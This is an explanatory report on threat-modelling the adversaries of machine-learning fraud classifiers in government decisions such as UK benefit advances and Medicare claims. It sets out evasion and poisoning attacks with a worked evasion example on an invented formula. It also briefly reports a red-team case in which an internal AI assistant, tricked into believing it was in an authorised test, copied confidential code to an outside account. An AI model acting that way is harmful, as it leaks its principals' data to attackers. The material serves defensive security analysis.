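# Modelling the adversary of machine-learning systems in high-stakes government decisions

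## Learned classifiers in government decisions, and who has reason to mislead them

Governments decide which benefit claims to pay at once, which tax returns to audit and which medical bills to question. They cannot check every case, so many agencies now use a learned classifier to pick the cases that staff will look at. A learned classifier is a program that sorts cases by a rule its developers fitted to past examples instead of writing by hand. It usually gives each case a numerical risk score, and the agency acts on cases whose score passes a set cut-off, called the threshold. Some of the people and firms subject to these decisions (the decision subjects) stand to gain if the score is wrong, and so may brokers, suppliers or officials who deal with the system.

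An adversary model is a description of such a person's goal, knowledge, capabilities and budget. It is part of a threat model, the wider statement of what an agency wants to protect, from whom, and against which routes of attack. Security researchers, economists, fraud investigators and lawyers describe the adversary differently, and a real decision makes the differences easier to follow.

### One claim, from application to training data

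In Britain, people who have just claimed Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to pay bills until their first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score these requests before it pays them. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's official record of the tool, published in December 2025, covers each step.

The benefit's computer system sends the details of the claim to the model in real time. Developers call a model's inputs its features; the department describes its own only as "claim characteristics". Before the model could score anyone, it had to be trained. In training, developers take old cases whose outcomes they know and adjust the rule until its scores match those outcomes as closely as possible. The known outcome of each old case is its label, and the department drew its labels from the history of past advances.

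The model estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent. If the request scores below the threshold and no other fraud control stops it, the department typically pays on the same day. If it scores high, it goes to a DWP employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines it. Nobody tells the employee the score or that a model picked the case. The department also mixes in a random sample of requests that the model rated as low risk, so that reviewers cannot treat a referral as evidence of fraud. A claimant whose request is declined can appeal in the ordinary way and can ask for another advance, and the underlying benefit claim continues separately.

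The model can flag an honest request (a false positive) or let a fraudulent one through (a false negative). Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more fraud but also flags more honest people, and raising it does the reverse. Reviewers see false positives and can correct them, but false negatives do not enter the review queue, which is the second reason for sampling low-risk requests.

DWP's fairness assessment from July, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that flagged requests proved fraudulent 2.9 times as often as requests in the random sample. The model therefore does better than chance, but most of its flags could still be wrong. The department estimates that fraud and error on advances amount to between zero and £60 million a year out of £0.8 billion paid, or at most 7.5 per cent by value. If the share by number were similar and the sample representative, at most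 about 22 per cent of flagged requests would be fraudulent.

The department counts a flag as correctly "fraudulent" in these figures if an employee refused to pay, and on that ground alone. Fraud is a legal conclusion, as Tillipman (2026) stressed in testimony on US healthcare fraud, and it differs from waste, clerical error or a payment that merely broke a rule. CMS, the US Medicare agency, makes the same point in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026), which says that its count of improper payments includes cases where someone sent in too little information to settle whether the payment was right. The distinction matters because a model learns from its labels, and an agency that trains one on labels like these will get a model that finds missing paperwork as readily as theft.

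In the last step, the outcomes of past requests become the labels for the next round of training. DWP retrains the model when its performance drops significantly or when a fairness check shows disparities between groups. In any system built this way, a false claim that staff approve, or that nobody reviews, can be recorded as an example of an honest one.

### Where agencies use them, and how much staff decide

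The best-documented deployment is small. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2025) reports that the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had one machine-learning model in use and four in development and testing, against an estimated £9.5 billion of benefit overpaid in a year. DWP told Parliament that over three years staff had refused about 7,000 advances flagged by the model, directly saving less than £5 million. At the 2024–25 volume of 1.4 million advances, that is roughly one refusal for every 600 advances paid.

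Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, pays more than a billion claims a year to over 1.4 million providers, according to GAO's *Medicare* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, said in November 2026 that it uses more than 300 models to monitor provider behaviour continuously and that investigators assess the alerts, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has ‘longer leash’ to fight fraud now* reported an earlier count of about 250 models. The official who gave that count put the daily load at 4 to 5 million claims for a team of about 500, or 8,000 to 10,000 claims per person.

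Only some of the models behind the Medicare figures use machine learning. Others are fixed rules, such as one that flags a provider who bills for more than 24 hours of care in a single day. The risk score also applies to the provider, whereas DWP scores each request. CMS has no authority to deny a claim on analytics alone, so contractors follow up a high score by interviewing patients, visiting premises and reading medical records. According to CMS's *Crushing Fraud*, the agency investigated 7,701 providers and suppliers during 2025, suspended payments to 537 and revoked the billing rights of 5,586.

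It is harder to tell how much of this activity starts with a model. GAO found that 137 of the 303 payment suspensions arising from the contractors' cases in 2024 had some link to the agency's main fraud-detection system, but the agency counts a link even where the system's information added little to the investigation. Many leads still come from complaints and from referrals by other bodies.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, listed 126 AI projects as of June 2025. Of these, 43 dealt with tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of the 43 were in operation, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The true number is probably higher, since GAO found tools for building criminal cases that the agency had left off its list. Most of the compliance tools produce a risk score or a recommendation, and an official decides whether to open an audit. Two act without prior human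 review. One holds back a tax refund when the return looks like identity theft, and an employee then examines the case. The other decides whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the agency had flagged for risk of identity theft.

Training data is less closely tied to outcomes here than in the British case. Accounting Today's *IRS leveraging AI for audits amid layoffs* describes audit-selection models that the agency trained on current returns, without relying on past audit results. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration has recommended that the agency use audit results to monitor and refine the models. Until it does, the models may flag a return as unusual when there is little evidence that such returns are wrong.

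Being flagged has a lighter consequence in student aid. The acting chief operating officer of the US Office of Federal Student Aid said at an event that MeriTalk covered that the office runs real-time fraud detection on its application form. An applicant whom the system flags can present further credentials to prove identity. Colleges tell the office who gets through and whether eligible students run into barriers, and the office can adjust the screen's sensitivity, which amounts to moving a threshold.

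Child-protection decisions concern families, and money is a minor part of them. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) reports on eight months spent inside an agency in the midwestern United States that served about 900 families. The study covered four algorithms (a wider term than learned classifier) in daily use for questions such as whether a foster placement would hold and whether a child was at risk of sex trafficking. It is too old to show what agencies run today, but its point about labels still holds. Public agencies' definitions of the outcome they want to predict are often poor and inconsistent. A tax audit ends in a figure, but a family's situation can stabilise and worsen again several times before anyone could call an intervention a success.

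In nearly all of these systems, a person reviews flagged cases before any penalty is imposed, and officials cite this as the main safeguard. Review is much better at correcting false positives against honest applicants than at catching dishonest applicants the model missed, because reviewers see cases that scored below the threshold only when a random check or a tip-off brings them in. An applicant who misleads the model into giving a low score therefore avoids human review too.

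### Why these decisions make unusual targets

The data used to compute the score comes largely from people with an interest in the result. "The hallmark of most fraud schemes is that people hide information," the head of the US pandemic-spending oversight committee told lawmakers in January 2026, in a hearing covered by FedScoop's *Government needs more agency buy-in to fight fraud with tech, officials say*. Intermediaries have their own motives. *Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models* (Sehatbakhsh, Daw and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical broker for government-backed loans who submits repeated queries without a client in need, to learn the risk level below which a debt will not go to a collection agency and use that knowledge in pricing.

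Banks and online shops also face people who try to mislead their classifiers. However, a bank can turn away a customer it distrusts, and the customer can try another bank. Nobody can choose a different tax authority, and a benefits office cannot refuse applications from a whole class of people because some of them lie. A government agency must keep accepting inputs from everyone, including people it has caught before.

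A public agency must often give reasons for a refusal, which protects honest applicants but can also inform dishonest ones. Applicants can also challenge refusals, and Tillipman treats transparency and an opportunity to appeal as conditions for using AI against fraud at all. The designer of a private system might cut off a suspicious user after two failed attempts, but a public agency that did the same would often break the law, or at least punish the people whom appeals exist to help.

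People ask for a Universal Credit advance because they need money before the first payment, so a mistaken flag can leave them waiting longer for it. For those whom the model flags and staff then approve, the median extra wait is only one day, but the median doesn't show the longest waits and excludes people whom staff refuse in error. The burden also differs between groups. DWP found that claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but staff upheld the flags on them only 0.58 times as often. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be flagged as UK nationals, and staff upheld the flags at about the same rate for both groups. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, people in the over-referred groups were more likely to have to find and supply extra evidence.

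Nationality does not seem to be the cause. The body that monitors EU citizens' rights in the UK, IMA (2026), saw confidential material on the model and was assured that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor in it. If so, other features must produce the gap. One explanation from DWP is that fraudsters misstate their circumstances, and their false requests may come to resemble the honest requests of a particular group. Where that happens, the false requests raise the scores of honest people in that group, and a stricter threshold would make their position worse.

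### An invented claim

DWP withholds the architecture of its model and the data behind it, and a real formula would in any case be a poor thing to print. An invented agency will do instead. It scores every claim on three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the claim if the score exceeds 0.5:

score = 0.5 × account newness + 0.3 × income mismatch + 0.2 × unusual filing time

Account newness is close to 1 for an account opened very recently. Income mismatch measures the gap between the income on the form and in other records, and the third feature is high for claims filed at an hour when few people file. Suppose a false claim has the values (0.9, 0.6, 0.5). Its score is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, and the agency sends it for review.

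An honest claimant who has just moved to the country and opened an account might have values of (0.9, 0.3, 0.2). The score is 0.45 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.58, a false positive. Only the income mismatch bears on whether a claim is true. The other two features, which carry 70 per cent of the weight, are in the formula because they correlated with fraud in past cases, and a person can change either without becoming any more or less entitled to the money.

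Four groups of specialists would describe the claimant at 0.73 differently. Security specialists see an attacker with a goal, some knowledge of the model and some power to alter its inputs, and try to find out what such an attacker could achieve. Economists see an applicant who weighs the burden of changing the data against the benefit of a better decision, and who changes the data only when the benefit is greater. Practitioners, meaning the investigators and officials who deal with fraud, expect the serious attacker to bypass the model, for instance with a stolen identity. Public lawyers start from an applicant who has rights against the agency, and they count officials among the people who may manipulate the result.

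## Why threat modelling for fixed software does not carry over unchanged

Software teams drew up threat models long before agencies adopted learned classifiers. They usually start from four questions, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* lists: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. The established ways of answering these questions depend heavily on the assumption that a programmer wrote the rules the software follows.

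### The method, applied to a hand-written checker

Suppose the invented agency also pays a heating grant. Under a regulation, residents qualify if they are 18 or over and have a monthly income below £1,200, and a programmer writes those conditions as code.

The security team first lists the assets, meaning the things it wants to protect: the grant money, applicants' personal data, the correctness of decisions and people's ability to apply. It then draws the data flows. An applicant fills in a web form, a server passes the answers to the checker, the checker looks up income in tax records, and the result goes to the payment system. Caseworkers can view and correct cases.

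The team marks the trust boundaries on this diagram, which are the places where data or requests pass between parties that the agency trusts to different degrees. One boundary lies between the applicant's browser and the server, another between the agency and the tax authority's database, and a third between caseworkers and the few administrators who can change the code.

At each boundary, the team goes through STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of the six kinds of attack it covers. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created it in 1999, and Microsoft popularised it.

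| Kind of attack | What it would mean for the checker | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone applies in another person's name | Identity checks |
| Tampering | Someone alters an income figure in transit, or the £1,200 limit in the code | Signed messages, restricted write access |
| Repudiation | A caseworker overrides a refusal and later denies it | Logs that staff cannot edit |
| Information disclosure | An applicant reads another household's file | Access control, encryption |
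| Denial of service | A flood of requests stops people applying before a deadline | Rate limits, spare capacity |
| Elevation of privilege | A caseworker gains an administrator's power to change the rule | Permission checks on every action |

The table does not include an applicant who lies about living in the country. The checker gives the right answer for the facts it received, and the agency treats the lie as fraud for investigators to handle. With fixed software, a team can treat protecting the program and verifying what people tell it as separate tasks.

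Bugs are also easy to define. If the programmer wrote "at most £1,200" where the regulation has "below £1,200", a colleague can find the line, correct it and add a test that fails if the mistake returns.

### What changes when the rule is learned

Now suppose the agency replaces the checker with the risk score from the earlier example, 0.5 × account newness + 0.3 × income mismatch + 0.2 × unusual filing time, and reviews any claim that scores above 0.5. The servers, databases and staff are the same, so everything in the table still applies, but the table no longer covers enough.

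**No specification defines the correct output.** The regulation determines what the checker should return for every applicant, but no document sets the score a claim should get. A tester who sees 0.73 can confirm only the arithmetic, because nobody knows whether the claim is false until someone investigates. Even then, one case proves little. About one in ten claims that deserve a fraud probability of 10 per cent will be fraudulent, so a low score on a fraudulent claim need not be a malfunction. A successful attack therefore looks like ordinary error. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), written for Microsoft, tells design teams to ask how they would notice wrong outputs that trigger no error report.

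**A valid, authorised input can be the attack.** The claimant whose false claim scored 0.73 could apply again with an older bank account and file in the middle of the day. Her values might then be (0.4, 0.6, 0.1), for a score of 0.20 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.40, and the agency would pay her without a review. She would log in under her own name and would not break into any system. The two details she changed would be true, though she would still be lying about her income. None of the six STRIDE categories describes lowering the score in this way. Marshall and colleagues write of access that is authenticated but "inappropriate", and admit there is a grey area.

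**Training data becomes part of the attack surface**, the set of points at which an attacker could act on the system. Unlike the checker, the classifier depends on old cases and their labels as well as on its code. Anyone who can corrupt this data, an attack called poisoning, can change the classifier's rule without touching the program. The diagram must therefore include the store of old cases, the staff who label them and any outside supplier of data.

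Microsoft (2026) says that training data and model weights, the numbers that training produces, need the same protection as source code. It gives the example of a login model that an attacker has trained to accept a picture of a raccoon with a monocle, so that anyone with the picture can log in. Marshall and colleagues are stricter and tell teams to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the data and its provider. They also want teams to list everyone who can contribute to the training set, which for a benefits agency includes the applicants.

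**A flaw is a region of inputs.** An income mismatch of 0.6 adds 0.18 to the score. The false claim then escapes review whenever 0.5 × account newness + 0.2 × unusual filing time is at most 0.32, which holds for 44 per cent of all possible combinations of those two features. The claimant can use any of these combinations, so if the agency blocked the exact claim that scored 0.40, a claim with an account newness of 0.41 would still get through. The agency also has no faulty line of code to correct, because the program multiplies and adds as it should.

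**Retraining can move a flaw instead of removing it.** Suppose investigators find some of these claims, label them as fraud and retrain the model. The new weights are 0.1 for account newness, 0.8 for income mismatch and 0.1 for filing time. The claim that scored 0.40 now scores 0.53 and goes to review. The share of combinations that let such claims escape review falls from 44 per cent to 2 per cent. The honest newcomer from the earlier example, whom the old formula flagged at 0.58, now scores 0.35 and gets paid at once.

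However, a thief who applies with a stolen identity and states an income close to the one on record can have exactly the same feature values as the newcomer. The old formula would have sent that claim to review, and the new one pays it. With an income mismatch of 0.3, the old formula passed 62 per cent of combinations of the other two features, and the new one passes all of them. The retraining may still have been worth doing, depending on which kind of fraud is more common and costs more, but a test built from the old false claims would show only the improvement.

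**Behaviour shifts as the population reacts.** The £1,200 limit gives the legally correct answer whoever applies, but the score relies on new accounts having gone together with fraud in past cases. If fraudsters turn to older accounts, or a bank closes and thousands of honest customers have to open new ones, that pattern weakens and errors increase even though nobody has changed the program. Retraining when performance drops, as DWP does, is one way to handle such shifts.

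### How Microsoft extended its guidance

The 2019 document by Marshall and colleagues supplements Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, the company's security requirements for its software teams. Half of it is questions for a design review, and the other half lists eleven threats specific to machine learning, most of them with suggested defences, a severity rating and a "traditional parallel" from ordinary computer security.

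The parallels translate the new attacks into terms that security engineers already use. Evasion, in which someone alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, corresponds to remote elevation of privilege and is rated "critical". Targeted poisoning corresponds to a compromised machine inside the network. Submitting inputs designed to set off false alarms corresponds to denial of service, though in a benefits office the alarms would overwhelm the review staff before they overloaded a server. The parallel suggested for model extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to build a working copy of it, ends in a question mark.

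These comparisons are better at conveying how bad an attack is than how to stop it. Elevation of privilege in the grant checker would mean a permission check was missing or broken. But the claimant who scored 0.40 obtained a payment she should not have had even though every permission check worked.

The suggested defences therefore differ from those for fixed software. Developers can include known attacks in the training data. They can choose features that move the score in only one direction, so that an applicant cannot offset a suspicious detail by adding innocent ones. They can also enforce a minimum delay between queries and round the confidence figures that the model returns. These last two measures suit a model that answers queries online. Someone who applies for a Universal Credit advance does not see a score, so there is nothing to round, and each query is a real application in a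 real person's name.

Microsoft's newer guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, puts more weight on what a team should decide before considering any attack. Teams list their assets, including less tangible ones such as correct answers and users' trust, and decide which actions the system must never take. They map how the system actually operates, including where a person must approve an action and how the system enforces that requirement.

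The company also advises ranking threats by severity alone, not by severity multiplied by likelihood, and using likelihood to shape the response, because even rare failures happen often when a system handles many cases. Medicare's fraud team deals with 4 to 5 million claims a day, so a one-in-a-million failure would occur four or five times daily.

Teams using traditional threat modelling have always knowingly accepted some risks. Microsoft unfairly describes the practice as assuming that teams can eliminate every risk, and contrasts it with AI, where it treats some remaining risk as normal. Microsoft's advice to limit the damage from a wrong output still makes sense for a classifier that will certainly produce some.

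Much of the newer guidance concerns generative AI, which writes text or takes actions. Two of Microsoft's main reasons for changing the method are that such a system can answer the same input differently each time, and that it may treat text in a document as an instruction (prompt injection). Neither is usually true of a risk score. A formula like the invented one gives the same claim the same score every time, and it cannot read instructions. It is still hard to threat-model because it has no specification.

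An agency that runs a conventional scoring model will therefore get more from the 2019 questions, although the defences listed with them rest on equally old research. Microsoft has not withdrawn the 2019 document, and *Complete AI threat modeling*, Microsoft's short summary of its current approach, still refers readers to it.

### MITRE ATLAS as a method

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of the ways intruders break into computer networks. ATLAS is its counterpart for AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain that traditional security models remain essential but do not cover some of the routes that AI opens to attackers.

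The catalogue has three main layers. A tactic is something the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, a technique is a way of achieving it, and a mitigation is a defence against particular techniques. (NIST, the US standards body, classifies the attacks themselves in a separate taxonomy, and NIST (2026) published a new draft of it for comment in November.)

Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, such as gaining a first foothold or stealing passwords. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, exist only in ATLAS. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a September paper on attacks against exposed language-model servers, includes a tactic called AI Attack Adaptation that is not in version 2026.07, so the list may have changed since. MITRE now publishes monthly, so an agency that relies on ATLAS should record which version it used.

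A team using ATLAS for threat modelling goes through the tactics in order and works out what each would involve for its own system. The exercise might run as follows for a benefits model.

- Reconnaissance covers what an outsider can read about the model. DWP's official record of its model is public, and the department's data scientists may have written papers or blog posts.
- AI Model Access ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to indirect contact through a service that uses it. Every applicant has the indirect kind.
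- AI Attack Staging includes training a substitute model and trying out claims on it. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this work offline, which makes it hard to counter.
- Impact includes the case where a business process looks normal although someone has altered it to their own advantage. A false claim that scores 0.40 fits this description well.

The team then looks up the techniques under each tactic. MITRE labels each technique by the type of system it applies to, and a classifier falls under "predictive AI". It also grades each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. The grades, from lowest to highest, are "feasible", "demonstrated" and "realized", where "feasible" means that the technique has worked in research. A small agency can begin with the realized techniques.

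Auditors can also use the links from techniques to mitigations to check an agency's defences. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) turns these links into rules that a computer can run against evidence of those defences. Under these rules, strong defences elsewhere cannot make up for a missing core mitigation. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends that testers combine ATLAS with ATT&CK to cover the ordinary stages of an attack, such as the theft of a caseworker's password.

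ATLAS fits public decisions less well where people lawfully change their behaviour. All 16 of its tactic definitions begin with "The adversary is", and the tactic closest to evasion, Defense Evasion, concerns AI-enabled security software such as malware detectors. A team can extend that tactic to cover a fraud score, but ATLAS has no test for deciding whether a person who lawfully waits a month before claiming belongs in the catalogue.

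There is also little evidence of how well such catalogues work. *Attacks, Defenses, and Tools* (Fazelnia, Khokhlov and Mirakhorli, 2022) presents an academic catalogue, built from a search that returned about 14,500 papers, that links each attack to defences and software tools. The paper leaves the question of whether system designers find it useful to future work.

### The case that this is ordinary systems security

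Many security engineers would say that the differences above are real but minor, because a classifier is only one component of a computer system and attackers usually target the easiest component. In the last entry of their list, Marshall and colleagues judge it easier to compromise the software beneath a model than to attack the learning directly. For example, an attacker who can log in as a caseworker and approve a claim does not need to know about account newness.

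The structure of ATLAS supports this view. When MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website, the catalogue had 16 tactics, 14 of them from ATT&CK, and version 2026.07 has the same proportion. Over roughly the same period, the number of techniques grew from 30 to about 101, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders. The catalogue has therefore gained many methods in five years but still has only two tactics, or attacker aims, that are specific to AI. The defences overlap as well. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a companion report to ATLAS called SAFE-AI maps its threats to NIST SP 800-53, the general list of security controls that US federal agencies already follow.

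Tests on working systems partly support this. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security firm Mandiant found prompt injection to be a primary route into companies' AI systems, alongside badly set file permissions and inadequate access controls. In one assessment, Mandiant's testers persuaded an internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, and it copied confidential code to an outside account they controlled. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage. But the outside site was on the company's approved list and the assistant was allowed to do everything it did, so the access controls worked as configured and did not stop the code from being copied out.

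In *Computer Systems Have 99 Problems, Let's Not Make Machine Learning Another One*, Mohaisen and Chen (2019) also question the research on adversarial machine learning itself. They counted more than 13,000 publications on the subject in 2019 alone and found that few examined a model inside the system that uses it. Many published attacks on malware detectors alter the numbers that reach the model. But a real attacker has to alter the program from which the detector computes those numbers, and the altered program may no longer run.

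Benefit claims have a similar constraint. An applicant cannot directly enter a smaller income mismatch, because the agency computes it by comparing her stated income with other people's records. She can reduce the mismatch by stating an income closer to the truth, but then she gains less from the fraud. Attacks that look easy in theory may therefore be impossible or pointless in practice, and an agency can prevent or discourage more of them by choosing features that applicants cannot change without difficulty or loss.

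This argument establishes where a team should begin. An agency with shared passwords and no record of who edited the training data should fix those problems before it studies evasion. The argument also answers much of the point about training data, because restricted write access, logs and checks on where the data came from are already the usual defences against officials, contractors and hackers who tamper with stored cases. However, these measures do nothing about a false claim that the agency pays and later trains on.

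A shifting population is also not unique to machine learning, because people respond to written rules too, for example by keeping their earnings just under a limit. The remaining difference is that the written rule stays correct when they do, while the score becomes less accurate and somebody has to measure by how much.

The other differences hold up better, and the standard controls show why:

- **Access control** keeps out people who have no right to use a system, but everyone has a right to apply for a benefit.
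- **Logging** will faithfully record the claim that scored 0.40. Nothing in the entry marks it as an attack, since there is no correct score to compare it with.
- **Rate limits** slow down a person who submits many claims to learn how the model responds. They do not affect someone who makes a single well-prepared claim, and a strict limit could shut out people who reapply because their circumstances have changed.

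A model's flaw can still be described as a region of inputs, but ordinary bugs can affect whole ranges of inputs too. With three features and a simple formula, anyone can calculate the weak region exactly, as above, and an agency could refuse to deploy any formula that lets easily changed features bring a false claim below the threshold. With hundreds of features and a more complicated model, the calculation may become impractical. The agency then has to search for weak regions by testing, and repeat the search after every retraining.

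Most of the work in the STRIDE table remains necessary, and none of this requires a separate security discipline with its own staff. But machine-learning systems also need a check that STRIDE lacks, because only evidence from outside the model can show that a low score was wrong. DWP's random sample of low-risk requests can supply that evidence if reviewers examine it closely enough. Random sampling comes from auditing, and fraud investigators used it before they had classifiers to test.

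## The security view: an attacker defined by goal, knowledge and capability

An agency can learn from random samples how many false claims got past its classifier last year, but not how the classifier would fare against someone who had studied it. Security researchers address this by specifying what a hypothetical attacker wants, knows and can alter. Unless they have a good reason not to, they assume that the attacker knows the whole system, and they trust only defences that still work under that assumption.

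Research on malicious PDF files shows why the security view starts from such a strong attacker. Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns* that two researchers, Šrndić and Laskov, built a learned detector for these files in 2013 and then tried to fool it. Their most aggressive attack worked on 0.025 per cent of the malicious files, and they suggested that the detector's complicated mathematics protected it. Biggio, Roli and colleagues doubted this. They used the slope of a model's score to work out which details to change, and fooled classifiers of the same mathematical type. Šrndić and Laskov later used this method on PDF detectors and found them vulnerable. The earlier success rate had been low because the attack was weak. An agency that tests a new model only on last year's false claims could be falsely reassured in the same way.

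### From Barreno's three dimensions to the NIST taxonomy

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning was suitable for hostile settings at all, and sorted the possible attacks along three dimensions. Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, summarise them as follows:

- Influence: a causative attack corrupts the data from which the model learns, while an exploratory attack acts only on new cases.
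- Security violation: an attack on integrity gets harmful cases through as false negatives. An attack on availability causes so many false positives that the system stops being useful.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one particular case, and an indiscriminate attack concerns any case in a wide class.

In these terms, the claimant whose false claim scored 0.73 is planning an exploratory, targeted attack on integrity. The labels identify the harm, but they aren't enough to predict her next move because they leave out what she knows and which details she can change.

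Biggio and Roli define an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, which together determine the attack strategy. Knowledge can cover the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the weights. An attacker who knows all four has white-box access. A grey-box attacker typically knows the features and the type of model but not the weights, and can collect similar data to train a substitute model. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers.

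Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker must at least know what task the model performs and what sort of change might affect it. A benefit claimant knows much more, because the application form lists most of what the agency asks about.

Capability covers whether the attacker can reach the training data or only new cases, and which changes to a case are feasible. An analyst can then calculate the attacker's strategy by finding which of the available changes best serves the goal, given what the attacker knows. Two analysts who agree on the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability should therefore arrive at much the same attack, and they can run it before the agency deploys the model.

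NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), set out to unify the competing versions of this scheme. For models that predict or classify, it keeps three goals: breaking availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy. Privacy includes the secrecy of the model itself, so model extraction falls under it. The taxonomy also separates attacks during training from attacks after deployment, and lists six capabilities. Attackers may control the training data, the model's parameters, the cases it scores or its source code, or may be able to submit queries. The sixth capability, "label limit", is really a restriction, under which attackers can add training cases but cannot choose their labels.

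That restriction fits benefit claims well. A claimant can put a false claim into the agency's records, but staff or an investigation decide whether it is recorded as fraud. Query access, which assumes a service that returns a label or a confidence figure for each query, fits less well.

Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary computer intrusion to other taxonomies. They also decline to set an acceptable level of risk, because they consider it specific to each use. An agency that adopts their categories still has to decide who its attackers are.

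### Six attackers in a government decision

The table applies the scheme to people and organisations with a reason to mislead a public decision.

| Attacker | Motive | Target | Knowledge | What it can change | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone applicant | A payment, or a faster one | Their own case | The form, public guidance, their own past decisions | Their answers, and some of their circumstances | One or two claims, little money |
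| Organised ring | Money in volume | Any cases that get through | Pooled results of many claims | Whole claims, including the identity behind them | Many claims, most of which it can afford to lose |
| Broker or adviser | Fees and repeat business | Clients' cases | Results across many clients | Which cases to submit, when, and how to word them | A steady supply of real cases |
| Insider | A bribe, a favour or a grudge | Chosen cases, or the rule itself | Possibly the features, weights and threshold | Records, labels, overrides, sometimes code | Little money, but a job to lose |
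| Hostile state | Disruption, or data about citizens | The whole system, or named people | Potentially everything, after an intrusion | Whatever the intrusion reaches, including suppliers' software | Large, over years |
| Malicious informant | Revenge, rivalry or control | Somebody else's case | Private facts about the victim | Tip-offs and complaints | A phone call |

The rows for the applicant and the broker have some support in the literature on government systems, where Sehatbakhsh and colleagues assume that the user is the adversary. The other rows are inferences from how agencies work. The hostile-state row describes a possibility an agency might plan for and is not based on a documented attack on a benefits model.

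The lone applicant and the ring may submit identical claims, but their goals differ. The applicant needs one particular claim to succeed, while the ring may be satisfied if ten of its 200 claims are paid. A defence that stops 95 per cent of attempts would deter most applicants, but the ring could carry on. Tests that report only an average success rate are therefore better for assessing the threat from the ring than from the applicant.

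Xiong and colleagues rank an attacker's power over data, from weakest to strongest, as reading it, injecting new records, modifying existing records, and corrupting it. Applicants can inject new records, and an insider may be able to modify existing ones. An insider who maintains the model has white-box access as part of the job.

The informant wants to raise another person's score. A former partner who reports a claimant for an undeclared job, hoping to cause a false positive, is making what Barreno would call a targeted attack on availability. Most discussion of availability concerns large numbers of false alarms, and an agency that watched only for those would miss an attack on one person. Lowering the threshold, the usual remedy for evasion, would make the informant's task easier.

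### Evasion as a search for the smallest change

The simplest mathematical version of evasion looks for the smallest change to an input that alters the model's output:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to score(x + δ) ≤ threshold

Here x is the list of feature values in the original claim and δ is the list of changes to them. ‖δ‖ is the length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

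If the score is a weighted sum, the answer takes one line:

distance = (score − threshold) / ‖w‖

where w is the list of weights, here 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for account newness, income mismatch and filing time. The calculation for the claim at (0.9, 0.6, 0.5) runs as follows.

1. The claim scores 0.73 and the threshold is 0.5, so the score has to fall by 0.23.
2. The length of the weight list is √(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = √0.38, or about 0.616. This is the most that the score can fall per unit of distance, and it falls at that rate only if the changes are in proportion to the weights.
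3. The shortest distance is therefore 0.23 / 0.616, or about 0.37.
4. Dividing the change in proportion to the weights lowers the three features by about 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12.

The new values are roughly (0.60, 0.42, 0.38). Before rounding, they score exactly 0.5, and the agency reviews only claims that score above 0.5. All the claims that score 0.5 lie on a plane, and the claimant has reached it by moving perpendicular to it.

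Most models are not weighted sums, but many behave like one when their inputs change only slightly. The attacker computes how steeply the score changes with each feature (the gradient), adjusts the features slightly to lower the score, trims the result back to the permitted range and repeats. Decision trees have no useful gradient because their scores change in jumps. For these, an attacker can search through possible changes, or build a smooth substitute model and hope that changes that work on the substitute also work on the original. An attacker without inside knowledge can estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is few for an online service but far more than the number of benefit claims one person makes.

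Aiming to land exactly on the threshold is a poor plan for an attacker who is unsure where it is. Biggio and Roli therefore prefer to model an attacker who has a fixed budget of change and pushes the score as far in the desired direction as the budget allows. For this claim, the lowest reachable score is 0.73 − 0.616 × budget, as long as no feature reaches zero. A budget of 0.2 lowers the score to 0.61, which the agency still reviews, and a budget of 0.5 lowers it to 0.42, which is below the threshold with some margin. Testers can repeat this over many claims and plot the share still caught at each budget, which gives what Biggio and Roli call a security evaluation curve. The curves of two classifiers can cross, so the classifier that is more accurate without an attack may be the worse choice under attack.

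### Why a table of claims differs from a picture

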